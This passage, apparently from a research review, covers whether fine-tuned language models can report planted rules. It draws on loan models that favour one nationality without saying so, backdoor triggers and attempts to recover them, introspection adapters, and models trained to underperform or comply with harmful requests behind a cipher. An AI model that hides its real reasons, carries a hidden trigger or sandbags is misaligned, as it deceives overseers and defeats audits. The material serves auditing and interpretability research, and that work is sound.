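The random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues planted, which general knowledge can't supply, belonged to 100 invented agents, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent had five weights between −100 and +100 and chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

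Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is its value on a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The models then made another 5,000 choices between new options, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights each model was actually using. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked each model ten times per agent how heavily it weighed the attributes, and averaged the answers.

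They compared these reports with the estimated weights, not the intended ones, so a model that had learned a preference imperfectly could still get credit for describing it accurately. But an imperfectly learned preference may keep some of the model's original common sense, such as favoring high ceilings, which could help it guess. To account for this, the researchers asked the original, untrained models the same questions and compared those answers with the trained models' weights.

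| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained original, reporting on the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences that nobody planted, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences that nobody planted, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

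A correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in its weights, compared with 1 per cent for the untrained original. The missing random-label copy matters little here, because a change in answer style can't produce a correlation with random numbers.

For the further training, the researchers gave each model the correct weights of 50 agents as examples and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The improvement to about 0.75 therefore isn't due to memorising the answers. It also carried over to 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers hadn't planted, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. This last result is harder to interpret because these preferences weren't random. The model's choices for Jean Valjean come from its own idea of what he would like, and another model with a similar idea might report the weights just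 as well.

Plunkett and colleagues also leave open how the models produce accurate reports. If Macbeth's choices favoured low ceilings, training on them may have given a model a separate tendency to describe him as liking low ceilings, which it could do without inspecting how it chooses condos. Their control rules out guessing from general knowledge, but it can't show whether a model inspects how it chooses or relies on this separate tendency.

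### Behaviour that anyone could guess

Blandfort and Pawar got a very different result when they studied behaviour that models already had. They used nine tests, each with several conditions, on topics ranging from demographic bias to lying under pressure. In the sycophancy test, for example, the conditions were academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user insisted on a different answer. The model then predicted these rates. Its score was the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates, and the researchers averaged the scores over the nine tests and twelve model configurations.

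| Source of the prediction | Given only a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. When all the models had seen the test questions, other models' descriptions of their own behaviour predicted the target model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Models' answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

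One of the nine tests, which resembles the loan officer case, has models make yes-or-no decisions on loans, jobs and parole. It measures how far the rate of favourable answers shifts when the applicant is not a 40-year-old white man. Models differ considerably on this test, so each could report something specific to itself. Yet when models were given only a description of the test, their self-reports correlated with the measured shifts at −0.11, compared with 0.15 for their answers about AI in general. When they were given the exact questions, both correlations were 0.26. These averages cover only seven of the twelve configurations because the other five gave rates too noisy to score.

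Asking about AI in general takes little effort, but it may overestimate the guess rate. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. If researchers ask the trained model "what do your decisions depend on?" and the control "what do AI loan officers' decisions depend on?", the control may name nationality more often because its question doesn't imply that it discriminates. Models didn't show this shift in the test of demographic bias, where they predicted a difference that could go in either direction, but it is still safer to ask every model the same question in the same words.

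The two experiments are compatible. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to have random preferences about things such as ceilings, so a model could get the right answer only from that training. Blandfort and Pawar studied tendencies that came from ordinary training. Many AI assistants share these tendencies, so a general theory of AI assistants predicts them fairly well and self-knowledge can add less. Blandfort and Pawar also asked a harder question, because they wanted rates across many situations, while Plunkett and colleagues asked about one kind of choice at a time. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model doesn't represent such a rate anywhere while it processes a single prompt.

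Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before. Researchers who train a loan model to give better reports should therefore repeat the counterfactual swaps after training.

Like the preference for low ceilings, a planted rule about a social attribute comes from the researchers. But as in the other experiment, a model may be able to name the rule from general knowledge alone. For example, it might name the clinical rule linking women to rheumatoid arthritis because the disease is more common in women.

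### Correcting the naming rate

Let r be the naming rate of the trained models (not the behaviour rate, for which the same letter stood earlier) and g the guess rate. Suppose that a model knows the rule and names the attribute in a share k of its self-reports. In the rest it guesses, and names the attribute with probability g. Then:

r = k + (1 − k)g

k = (r − g)/(1 − g)

Examiners use the same correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. It assumes that trained models that don't know the rule guess it as often as the control models do, so the choice of control matters. It also assumes that a model that knows the rule will always name it. If a norm against citing gender stops some models from doing so, k will be too low. Finally, it assumes that a model either knows the rule or doesn't, although a model might have only a slight inclination towards the right answer, enough to change its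 guess.

A rising guess rate can lower the corrected figure even when the reports are no worse. *Self-CTRL* (2026) found a similar effect with a score that credits an explanation only for how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour. Training a model to follow its stated rules made it more predictable in general. The accuracy of a predictor that had never seen the rules rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent, which left less for the explanations to add.

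In their detergent experiment, Nisbett and Wilson corrected the students' behaviour for coincidence but did not correct their reports for guessing. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number the pairs had influenced. They made this estimate by taking the number who gave the target answer after seeing the pair and subtracting the number who gave it without seeing the pair. This "awareness ratio" ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. It could exceed 100 per cent because the reports still included guesses.

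The likelihood ratio, r/g, answers a different question. It gives how many times more likely a trained model is than a control model to name the attribute, and so how much a single report should change an investigator's mind. An invented example compares a gender rule with a nonsense code:

| | Gender | Nonsense code |
|---|---|---|
| Naming rate in trained models (r) | 60% | 25% |
| Guess rate in control models (g) | 45% | 1% |
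| Corrected for guessing, (r − g)/(1 − g) | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood ratio, r/g | 1.3 | 25 |

The corrected figures are almost the same, so the models learned the two rules about equally often. But a single report that names the code is much stronger evidence that a model has learned the rule than one that names gender. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has learned the rule, a report naming gender raises that to 13 per cent, and a report naming the code raises it to 74 per cent. A report that leaves out the attribute is weak evidence for both rules, because most models that haven't learned the rule leave it out, and so do many that have.

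A high guess rate also makes the corrected figure less precise. With 100 independent reports from the trained models and 100 from the controls, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.46 for gender and from about 0.15 to 0.32 for the code. The likelihood ratio is less precise when the guess rate is low. Only one of the 100 control reports named the code, so the true guess rate could easily be 5 per cent instead of 1, which would cut the ratio from 25 to 5. Researchers who want to rely on a low guess rate need many more reports from control models, perhaps 1,000. They also need several separately trained copies, since 100 answers from one copy show only what that copy learned.

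When the guess rate is near 100 per cent, as it is for the income rule, the correction is no longer useful because the trained models can hardly score higher. Researchers have to ask the models for the threshold instead.

### Planting the rule in both directions

For a social attribute, researchers can set the guess rate themselves by asking for the direction of the rule. They train half of the copies to favour men and half to favour women, then ask each copy which gender it favours. Copies that merely repeat a stereotype give the same answer whichever way they were trained, so half of them are right.

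Suppose that 30 per cent of the reports from one group of models reflect the learned rule and the rest are guesses, four-fifths of which are "men". A second group never learned the rule, so all of its reports are guesses, with the same share of "men".

| | Correct in copies that favour men | Correct in copies that favour women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that know the rule in 30% of reports | 86% | 44% | 65% |
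| Models that never know the rule | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Researchers who had trained only the copies that favour men would see 86 per cent accuracy, but the stereotype alone would produce 80 per cent. Averaging accuracy over both directions removes the effect of the stereotype, however strong it is. If a is the average accuracy, the share of reports based on knowledge is k = 2a − 1, which here gives 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30. Unlike the correction of the naming rate, this calculation requires no control model.

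This method requires models to draw on the learned rule equally often whether it favours men or women. If they do so in 50 per cent of reports when it favours men but only 10 per cent when it favours women, the average accuracy falls to 59 per cent and the estimate to 0.18, although the true average is still 0.30. This could happen if a rule that goes against the stereotype is harder to plant, or if a model is more likely to report one bias than the other. Researchers should therefore report the two accuracies separately and use control models to measure how strongly guesses favour one answer. They should also count refusals separately, because a refusal to choose a gender isn't a wrong guess.

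Plunkett and colleagues use random weights, which extend this test from two directions to a whole scale. For a rule about gender or nationality, testing two directions is enough to keep researchers from mistaking a well-known stereotype for self-knowledge.

### Guessing an arbitrary marker

Language models can also guess an arbitrary marker without having learned the rule, because their training text describes backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker trains into a model so that a certain word or symbol triggers a chosen behaviour. If researchers ask a loan model that has not been trained on a hidden rule what its decisions depend on, it will probably list income, debts and employment. If they ask whether anything secretly triggers its approvals, it may well suggest a code word or odd formatting. The 1 per cent guess rate in the invented example is plausible for the first question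 but could be far too low for the second.

Offering a list of answers raises the guess rate much further. If the question names the four fields on the form and asks which one matters, a model that picks at random would choose the reference code 25 per cent of the time. The trained models' naming rate of 25 per cent would then be no better than chance, and the corrected figure would be zero.

Some markers also have associations that make them easier to guess. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people can explain even an unfamiliar influence by looking for a connection in meaning between cause and effect. A model could do the same with a code such as "GOLD", which sounds like something a bank would approve. A final K has no such link to a loan, though a model might still tend to suggest certain letters first.

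Researchers can reduce these guesses by asking for the whole rule. A control model that names the reference code still has to pick the right final letter out of 26. Researchers can also draw the marker at random for each trained copy, so that one copy approves codes ending in K and another approves codes ending in D or R. A model that always suggests the same letter will then be right only in the few copies whose rule uses it.

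## Asking for the rule when the attribute is arbitrary or neutral

A loan model that leaves the reference code out of its self-report probably does so because it doesn't know the rule, or has learned the rule but can't put it into words, rather than to withhold an improper reason. How researchers ask and how they score the answer determine which of these a test can detect.

### Forms of question and their scoring

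When researchers ask an open question, such as "What do your decisions depend on?", they need a way to judge whether the answer matches the planted rule. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4 for this after comparing its judgments with human ones on 78 answers and finding that they agreed on about 95 per cent.

Some judges are far more lenient. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judge to accept "I have issues with response length" from a model that writes overlong replies, although this omits whether the replies are too long or too short. By that standard, "income matters" would be a correct report from a loan model that approves only low earners. When the attribute is a nonsense string, a program can score the answer by measuring how much of the string the answer contains.

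In a multiple-choice question, the model only has to recognise the rule, which helps if the attribute is hard to name. But this format also makes the rule easier to guess, and the model can choose an option because of its wording.

Researchers can also prompt for a reason right after a decision by writing the start of the model's answer, such as "yes, because", and letting the model continue. The continuation comes after the decision, unlike a reasoning trace, and concerns a single case, unlike a self-report. Even an accurate continuation may give only part of the rule. If a model buys used cars and also any new car under $20,000, its reason for buying a used car needn't mention price. Researchers can score continuations by testing whether they help someone else predict the model's other decisions.

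### Rules about words

Sherburn and colleagues did most of their work by June 2023, so they tested models that are now long out of date. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, is still a good example of how to define a correct answer. Each input is a string of five words or digits, such as "pig dog 4 cat lizard", and a rule labels it True or False. There are 29 kinds of rule, including "contains the word W", "ends with the word W" and "contains a digit".

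Ordinary examples leave such rules ambiguous. If "dog" always appears in lower case, the examples don't show whether "DOG" counts. The researchers therefore altered inputs in 15 ways, such as changing capitals, misspelling words, moving words to another position, replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato", and inserting an instruction to label the input True. A model that still classifies these inputs correctly is probably following the intended rule or one very close to it.

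In the first experiment, the researchers conveyed the rule only through 64 labelled examples in the prompt, half of which were altered. They tested each model on the three kinds of rule it classified best.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies ordinary inputs correctly | 99% | 100% |
| Classifies altered inputs correctly | 90% | 93% |
| Picks the true rule from two options | 45% | 100% |
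| States the rule in its own words | 7% | 72% |

The two models classified almost equally well, but only GPT-4 could usually state the rule, so accurate classification is poor evidence that a model can describe what it does. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) makes the same point about newer models, some of which learn logical rules from examples about as well as people do. These models may be using an approximation that no simple sentence describes, and people also learn some rules they can't state.

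GPT-4's 72 per cent measures how well it works out a rule from evidence it is given. The researchers found that a person needs only 16 examples to do the same. To test something closer to self-knowledge, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 ordinary and 500 altered inputs, until it classified more than 90 per cent of both correctly for ten kinds of rule. They then asked it to state the rule in 200 problems, and it got none right.

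On multiple-choice questions, the fine-tuned model's accuracy ranged from 84 per cent for "contains the words W and W′" to 8 per cent for "does not start with the word W". Guessing would give 50 per cent, so something must have drawn the model towards the wrong option in the 8 per cent case. Its accuracy was also low (17 per cent) on the other negative rule, "does not contain the word W", so it may have been avoiding options with "not" in them. Researchers who use this format should check that a control model has no such preference.

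Sherburn and colleagues also trained the model on 500 correct explanations and tested it on a kind of rule that these explanations left out. It still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds, and its best result was 40 per cent. Many of its wrong answers contained the right word:

| Planted rule | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Contains "bat" at least 3 times | Repeats the word "bat" and contains the word "bat" |
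| Ends with "sharp" | Contains the word "sharp" and a noun |
| Contains "broke" | "broke" is in position 4 and is not capitalised |
| Does not contain "suffix" | Contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s" |

All four answers would count towards a naming rate, because each names the word the label depends on. But all four misstate the rule, and the last one reverses it. Naming the word also doesn't show that the model knew anything about itself. Even after fine-tuning, every question came with 32 labelled examples, so the model could have picked out whichever word kept recurring.

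The zero is also hard to interpret. GPT-3 was bad at stating rules even when the examples contained all the evidence, so the same general weakness may explain why it failed to state a rule it was trained on. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have done little more than attach a simple classifier to the model's final activations, leaving nothing that the model could describe. Sherburn and colleagues suggest this second explanation but did not test it.

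### Prompted explanations in Pando

The labelled examples are the main weakness of ArticulateRules as a test of self-knowledge. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained the rule into the model's weights and used attributes with everyday names. They made 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Each copy answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy.

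Every case has ten named fields. For a car, these are brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition, each with two possible values, and five numbers such as fuel economy and price. The planted rule is a randomly drawn decision tree, a set of yes-or-no checks where each answer leads to another check or to a decision. The simplest trees use one field and the largest use four. The researchers trained each copy on 100,000 cases and kept only copies that followed their tree in more than 95 per cent of test cases.

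A third of the copies learned only to give the decision, and another third also learned to give the true reason for it. The rest learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the first. For example, a model in this group might decide whether to buy a car by its condition but explain every purchase by the car's colour.

The researchers then tested how much the models' explanations revealed. They took ten decisions by each model, added "because" to each, and let the model write up to ten more tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from the ten cases, decisions and explanations, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure without the explanations.

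| What the model learned to give | Decisions predicted correctly without explanations | Decisions predicted correctly with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Decision and true reason | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| Decision and false reason | 75.0% | 73.1% |

Models trained only on decisions mostly wrote nothing after "because" or made up a reason. One model, which bought a car if it was used and rejected it if it was new, stopped after "yes, because". What the models wrote improved the predictions by only 1.4 points, and each figure in the table is uncertain by about 2 points either way. The improvement was about 3 points for trees with one or two fields and disappeared for trees with three or four, so a few explanations may have named the right field when the rule was simple.

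True reasons improved the predictions by almost 9 points, so the procedure can use an accurate explanation. But the true reasons aren't evidence of self-knowledge, because the models learned them in training along with the decisions. The models with false reasons learned their explanations the same way and followed their real rule just as reliably.

A lack of vocabulary can't explain why the models trained only on decisions did so badly, since the word "used" was in the description of the car and isn't sensitive. Damage from training is a likelier cause, because these models were trained to give one-word answers 100,000 times. Plunkett and colleagues also trained models on decisions alone, but with far larger models and far fewer examples, and those models could report what they had learned.

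Zhong and colleagues also tried tools that examine the model's internals. The best was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. For models trained only on decisions, it raised the share of correct predictions to 79.7 per cent. It helped even more with identifying the fields in the tree. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and superfluous fields, the inferred rules scored 78 with the tool and 62 without it. The models' computations therefore contained information about the rule that their explanations lacked, though a field can influence a decision without the model being able to report it.

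### From the effect back to the trigger

A nonsense trigger has no field name, so a model asked for its rule has to produce the string itself. It also has to reverse what it learned. During fine-tuning, a loan model learns to write "approve" after reading an application whose code ends in K. When researchers ask what leads it to approve, it has to start from "approve" and produce the K.

Language models can be bad at this kind of reversal. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time when the training sentences gave the description before the name, but never when they gave the name first. In the latter case, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one from the training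 set. Rewording the facts and using larger datasets didn't help.

Models don't have this problem when the fact is in the prompt, where they reverse it easily. This is another reason not to assume that a model that can state a rule from examples in its prompt could also state one it learned through fine-tuning.

An obvious remedy is to train in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names left intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried a similar approach on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in which they had planted five hidden triggers, ranging from a single word to a run of repeated symbols. Each trigger caused misbehaviour, such as writing insecure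 code. They made the reversed examples by swapping prompt and response, so the model practised writing the prompt that would have led to a given response.

The researchers then told each model what a backdoor is and asked it to propose the trigger that it might contain. They scored a proposal by its overlap with the real trigger:

overlap = (words in both) / (words in either)

A perfect answer scores 1. The model made several proposals per question, and only the best one counted. In a first test with two triggers, models without reversed examples scored 0. With reversed examples they scored 0.02 and 0.04, even when the researchers took the best of 200 proposals. Earlier work reported better results for reversed examples with larger models and simpler triggers, so these figures may not hold for stronger models.

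Shen and colleagues next added reinforcement learning. Whenever the model proposed a trigger, a program attached it to ten prompts and checked how often the original poisoned model misbehaved. Proposals that worked earned a reward, with a bonus for being short. The program never used the real trigger. After this training, the models scored between 0.54 and 1.0 with only five proposals per question. In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero at first and then rose suddenly.

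It is doubtful that this amounts to self-knowledge. With eight proposals for each of 100 prompts over ten rounds of training, a model gets about 8,000 attempts and learns which ones worked. In that many attempts, it might find a common word by trial and error even if it started with no idea of the trigger. A good control would have a clean copy make the proposals while the poisoned model tests them. If the clean copy found the trigger just as quickly, the poisoned model's success would be due to trial and error.

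The experiment also shows the limits of scoring by overlap. One trigger consisted of ten identical symbols. The model proposed five, which also worked but scored only 0.55. The model that wrote insecure code proposed various ordinary phrases that nobody had planted but that had the same effect as its trigger. Such an answer scores zero even though it correctly describes the model's behaviour.

### Training models to report what they learned

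Researchers can train models to report learned behaviour in general, rather than to find one particular trigger, and then test them on behaviours that this training didn't cover. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to mention its own topic, such as basketball, only if the message began with a certain numerical code. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights that fits onto any of the copies and should let it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

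The researchers tested the adapter on 100 copies left out of its training and scored the answers out of 5. The average rose from 1.2 without the adapter to 4.8 with it. The score was still about 4.6 for copies whose trigger was an invisible character, which wasn't used in the adapter's training. An arbitrary trigger therefore didn't prevent a model from reporting the behaviour it triggered. But the researchers asked only for the topic, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could name the code.

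Shenoy and colleagues extended this method to a much wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned 682 models of eight kinds and trained what they call an introspection adapter. One kind resembles models with planted rules about neutral attributes. Its 98 models each follow a rule of thumb, such as always buying the cheapest home or choosing the database that goes back furthest. Models of other kinds have odd habits, such as bringing up tidal pools, or behave strangely only after a trigger.

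The researchers tested the adapter on models they had left out of its training, covering five of the eight kinds. With the adapter, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, described its behaviour correctly in 77.3 per cent of answers, and a version with 0.6 billion parameters did so in 37.7 per cent. Without the adapter, the figure was under 10 per cent at every size.

Shenoy and colleagues took several precautions to keep incidental cues from giving the behaviour away:

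- If a home-buying model learned from answers that said "because it is the cheapest", it could later repeat the phrase without knowing how it chooses. The researchers had another model rewrite these answers, removing mentions of the rule but keeping the choice and the rest of the reasoning.
- A model with a trigger could learn that any odd string calls for odd behaviour. The researchers gave each such model 1,000 extra cases in which other triggers led to normal replies. Half of these cases used triggers that were active in other models.
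- For habits that were meant to be rare, they mixed the examples with ordinary chat, so that only 6 to 15 per cent of the training data showed the habit.

The adapter still guesses. It has learned what kinds of behaviour researchers tend to plant, and it often reports them in models that don't have them. Two models from another project deliberately underperformed in certain tests. With the adapter, they reported something of this kind in 33.0 per cent of answers, but other misbehaving models did so in 15.8 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

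The 77.3 per cent should be compared with how often models that learned a different behaviour still report this one when the adapter is applied. The figure of under 10 per cent doesn't measure that guess rate, because it comes from models without the adapter. The rate is probably tiny for tidal pools. It could be considerable for the cheapest home, since some of the questions describe the task and home buyers obviously look for low prices. The lenient judge also makes guessing easier by accepting answers of roughly the right type.

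There is nevertheless good evidence that the models already contained the information that the adapter helped them report. Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector added to the activations at one layer, and the vector alone more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Because the vector is the same for every model, it can't contain the details of any one model's behaviour, so apart from lucky guesses, those details must come from the fine-tuned model itself. A model that fails to answer a direct question may therefore have learned more than its answer suggests. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

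Even with the adapter, models may fail to report their triggers. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests if these arrived in a cipher. The reports revealed the harmful compliance in seven of the nine, but didn't mention the cipher. They attribute the omission to the models never having learned to write the ciphers' names, which appeared only in users' messages. A loan model is in the same position, since it reads reference codes but writes only "approve" or "reject".

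In all these experiments, researchers chose the behaviour in advance. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead trained adapters to report unintended side effects of fine-tuning. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and measured how each had become safer or riskier than its original in 13 categories. The adapters could report such changes in new models and new categories. Because no rule was planted, the correct answers came from safety tests, and their accuracy depends on those tests.

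### When a failure to name the attribute is informative

A correct report of an arbitrary marker is strong evidence, but a failure to report it is much weaker evidence, because the marker may be a rare string that a model hardly ever writes. Suppose a model would produce a nonsense code once in 10 million answers before training, and training makes this 1,000 times more likely. The model has clearly learned something about the code, but it will still name the code only once in 10,000 answers, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the code never appears in 100 self-reports.

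Researchers can look for such hidden knowledge by measuring probabilities instead of relying on the model's written answer. They give the model the beginning of a report, such as "I approve applications whose code ends in", and compare the probability of K with that of letters that played no part in training. Berglund and colleagues did this with their invented names and found no difference, so their models weren't just failing to produce a name they had partly learned. Where open models aren't available, a multiple-choice question with several equally strange codes serves much the same purpose. Asking the model to copy the marker is also useful, because a model that can't reproduce a string in its prompt can't be expected to recall it.

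A rule based on a neutral attribute with an everyday name and a random direction or threshold avoids both rare strings and easy guesses, provided that the model has to report the random part as well. "Buy the cheapest home" is not such a rule, because a model could guess it from common sense. Having many fields also makes guessing harder. With ten fields, as in Pando, a model that guesses at random names the right field 10 per cent of the time and gets both field and direction right 5 per cent of the time.

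The attribute must also be neutral in practice, which a postcode often isn't, because it can indicate race or class.

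## Interpreting silence about gender, nationality and other sensitive attributes

A loan model that decides by nationality but never gives nationality as a reason may leave it out because it has learned that the reason is improper. *Do models say what they learn?* by Andy Arditi and co-authors (2025), the source of the loan officer example, found this silence about nationality, and also a good deal of silence about attributes that a loan officer may properly discuss.

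### A loan model trained to favour Canadians

Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Each applicant wanted $5,000, and a program drew the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality and income at random. Incomes ranged from $50,000 to $65,000, and expenses typically differed from income by about $1,000. Many applicants therefore spent slightly more than they earned, so the model could argue for or against them.

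The prompt told the model to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its analysis, and then recommend approval or rejection. In reinforcement learning, a recommendation counted as correct if it approved a Canadian or rejected an American. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, the right layout up to 0.5, and a valid answer up to 0.5. The content of the analysis earned no points.

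The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applications. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of its reasoning traces, compared with 42.8 per cent before training. Typically the model was just repeating the applicant's details at the start, and it never gave nationality as a reason. The results were essentially the same when the researchers planted the opposite rule, so an original preference for Canadians can't explain them.

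The researchers also gave the model two applications that differed only in nationality. Each applicant was a 65-year-old male administrator with a bachelor's degree, an income of $63,265 and expenses of $64,355.

| | Canadian applicant | American applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The $1,090 deficit | Not a major concern | A possible sign of financial strain |
| The $5,000 loan | Relatively small compared with his income | A significant portion of his income |
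| Other points | His job and education suggest that he can manage more debt | At 65, he may soon retire |
| Recommendation | Approve | Reject |

Either trace would look reasonable on its own. A reader would have to compare the two to see that the model assessed the same deficit differently depending on the applicant's nationality.

### When a mention counts as a reason

To separate mentions from reasons, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each trace mentioned the attribute and whether the recommendation depended on it. The second question is much harder to answer. Under a rule that approved only applicants with a master's degree, the model wrote that one rejected applicant's high school degree "may limit their career advancement", and the judge counted this as a reason. The judge did not count a remark that education might matter less for another rejected applicant, aged 64, than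 for someone younger. Among approved applicants, it counted a remark that a master's degree usually means higher earnings, but not one that the degree indicated an educated background.

Even the remarks that the judge accepted understate the role of education. It decided every one of these cases, but it came third in the accepted trace, after cash flow and job stability. Arditi and colleagues therefore think their method probably overestimates how faithful the traces are.

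Other researchers have used stricter standards. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, count an explanation only if it makes clear that the attribute was the main reason for the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, a model has to restate the inserted reasoning and attribute its decision to it. A stricter standard wouldn't change the nationality result, because no trace met even the lenient one, but it could considerably change the naming rates for education and occupation.

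Counting keywords would be worse than any of these methods. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models explain the predictions of a separate model. The explanations mentioned protected attributes only 1.1 to 6.8 per cent of the time. Outside one dataset on student performance, 45 of the 46 mentions were assurances that the predictive model had not used the attribute. If a loan model with a planted nationality rule wrote such an assurance, a keyword count would record the false denial as a correct report of the rule.

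### Rules about education, occupation and income

If impropriety were the only cause of silence, a model should readily name an attribute that lenders are allowed to consider. Arditi and colleagues tested this by planting rules about three groups of attributes:

- protected attributes (nationality and gender);
- attributes that might be relevant to a loan (age, education and occupation);
- a financial attribute (net income, meaning income minus expenses).

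The model learned nearly all of these rules, although it never fully learned to approve only applicants with a high school degree. For most attributes, the naming rate changed little during training and stayed modest. The clear exception was the rule to approve applicants with a positive net income, which the model often cited. Under the gender rule, the share of traces that mentioned gender rose from about 75 to 98 per cent, but the model still seldom gave gender as a reason.

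The low naming rates for occupation and education suggest that impropriety is not the whole cause, since no norm stops a loan officer from writing that a nurse has a stable job. But the researchers describe this comparison as more preliminary than the nationality result, because it depends on the difficult second question to the judge. A rule about a respectable attribute can also be embarrassing to state. A loan officer may be willing to say that a master's degree helps an applicant, but not that everyone without one should be turned down.

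Two other findings suggest that models aren't especially likely to stay silent about protected attributes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) examined how models without planted rules explained their predictions. On a dataset about income, highly misleading explanations were about as common for race, sex and age as for the average feature, with risk ratios close to 1.0, compared with 1.60 for education level. Wang and colleagues' medical models, which did have planted rules, mentioned race far more often than age. However, those models could justify using race on medical grounds, while a loan officer has no comparable justification for using nationality.

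A model can also name the right attribute and still mislead the reader, as happened with net income. When the planted rule was to approve only applicants with a negative net income, the model described a $90 surplus as barely covering the applicant's expenses and called a $940 deficit insignificant. The judge correctly recorded net income as an important factor in such traces, but a reader would conclude that the model preferred applicants with a surplus, which is the opposite of the rule.

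### Three explanations of the silence

Training may have linked "Canadian" to "approve" in a way that the model can't put into words. The model may instead avoid stating a reason it treats as improper. Or it may never have written the reason during training, so there was no statement of it to reward.

The model may have been unable to report what its decisions depended on. It had the vocabulary, since it wrote "Canadian" or "American" in more than four traces out of ten. The experiment provides little other evidence about inability, because the researchers read only reasoning traces and never asked the model directly. In the discussion below the post, one reader argued that models usually don't know what they have learned. Another cited work on models that could describe behaviour acquired in fine-tuning, such as writing insecure code. The first reader accepted this for simple cases, but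 suggested that such a model already had a concept of unsafe code that training activated, whereas it probably has no existing concept of favouring Canadians. Work by Plunkett and colleagues weakens this objection. They trained GPT-4o to have random preferences, and it could partly report them, even though no model has an existing concept of an agent that gives five arbitrary weights to the features of condos. A model with 7 billion parameters may still be unable to do the same.

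The evidence from occupation and education shows that naming rates can be low without avoidance. Avoidance could still explain why this chat model never gave nationality as a reason.

**Lack of reward.** The researchers used a training method called GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt, here eight, and compares their rewards. Response i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

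Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If none of the eight responses gives nationality as a reason, training cannot reinforce that reason. If one response does and reaches the correct recommendation, training reinforces it only while some of the other seven are wrong. Once all eight are correct and properly formatted, they earn the same reward, so training no longer favours any of them.

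So the model has to write the reason early, before it learns to apply the rule without writing it. If the original model would give nationality as a reason once in 100,000 traces, and training samples 40,000 traces, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them gives that reason. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an April 2025 essay about the same loan model, describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning. Whichever is more common when the rewards level off tends to remain.

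### Evidence from the training process

Arditi and colleagues looked for signs of this process in the original model. For each rule, they measured whether traces that used the attribute as a reason were more likely to end in the correct recommendation. Their measure was the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of correct and wrong recommendations among traces that use the attribute, and c and d are the corresponding numbers among traces that don't.

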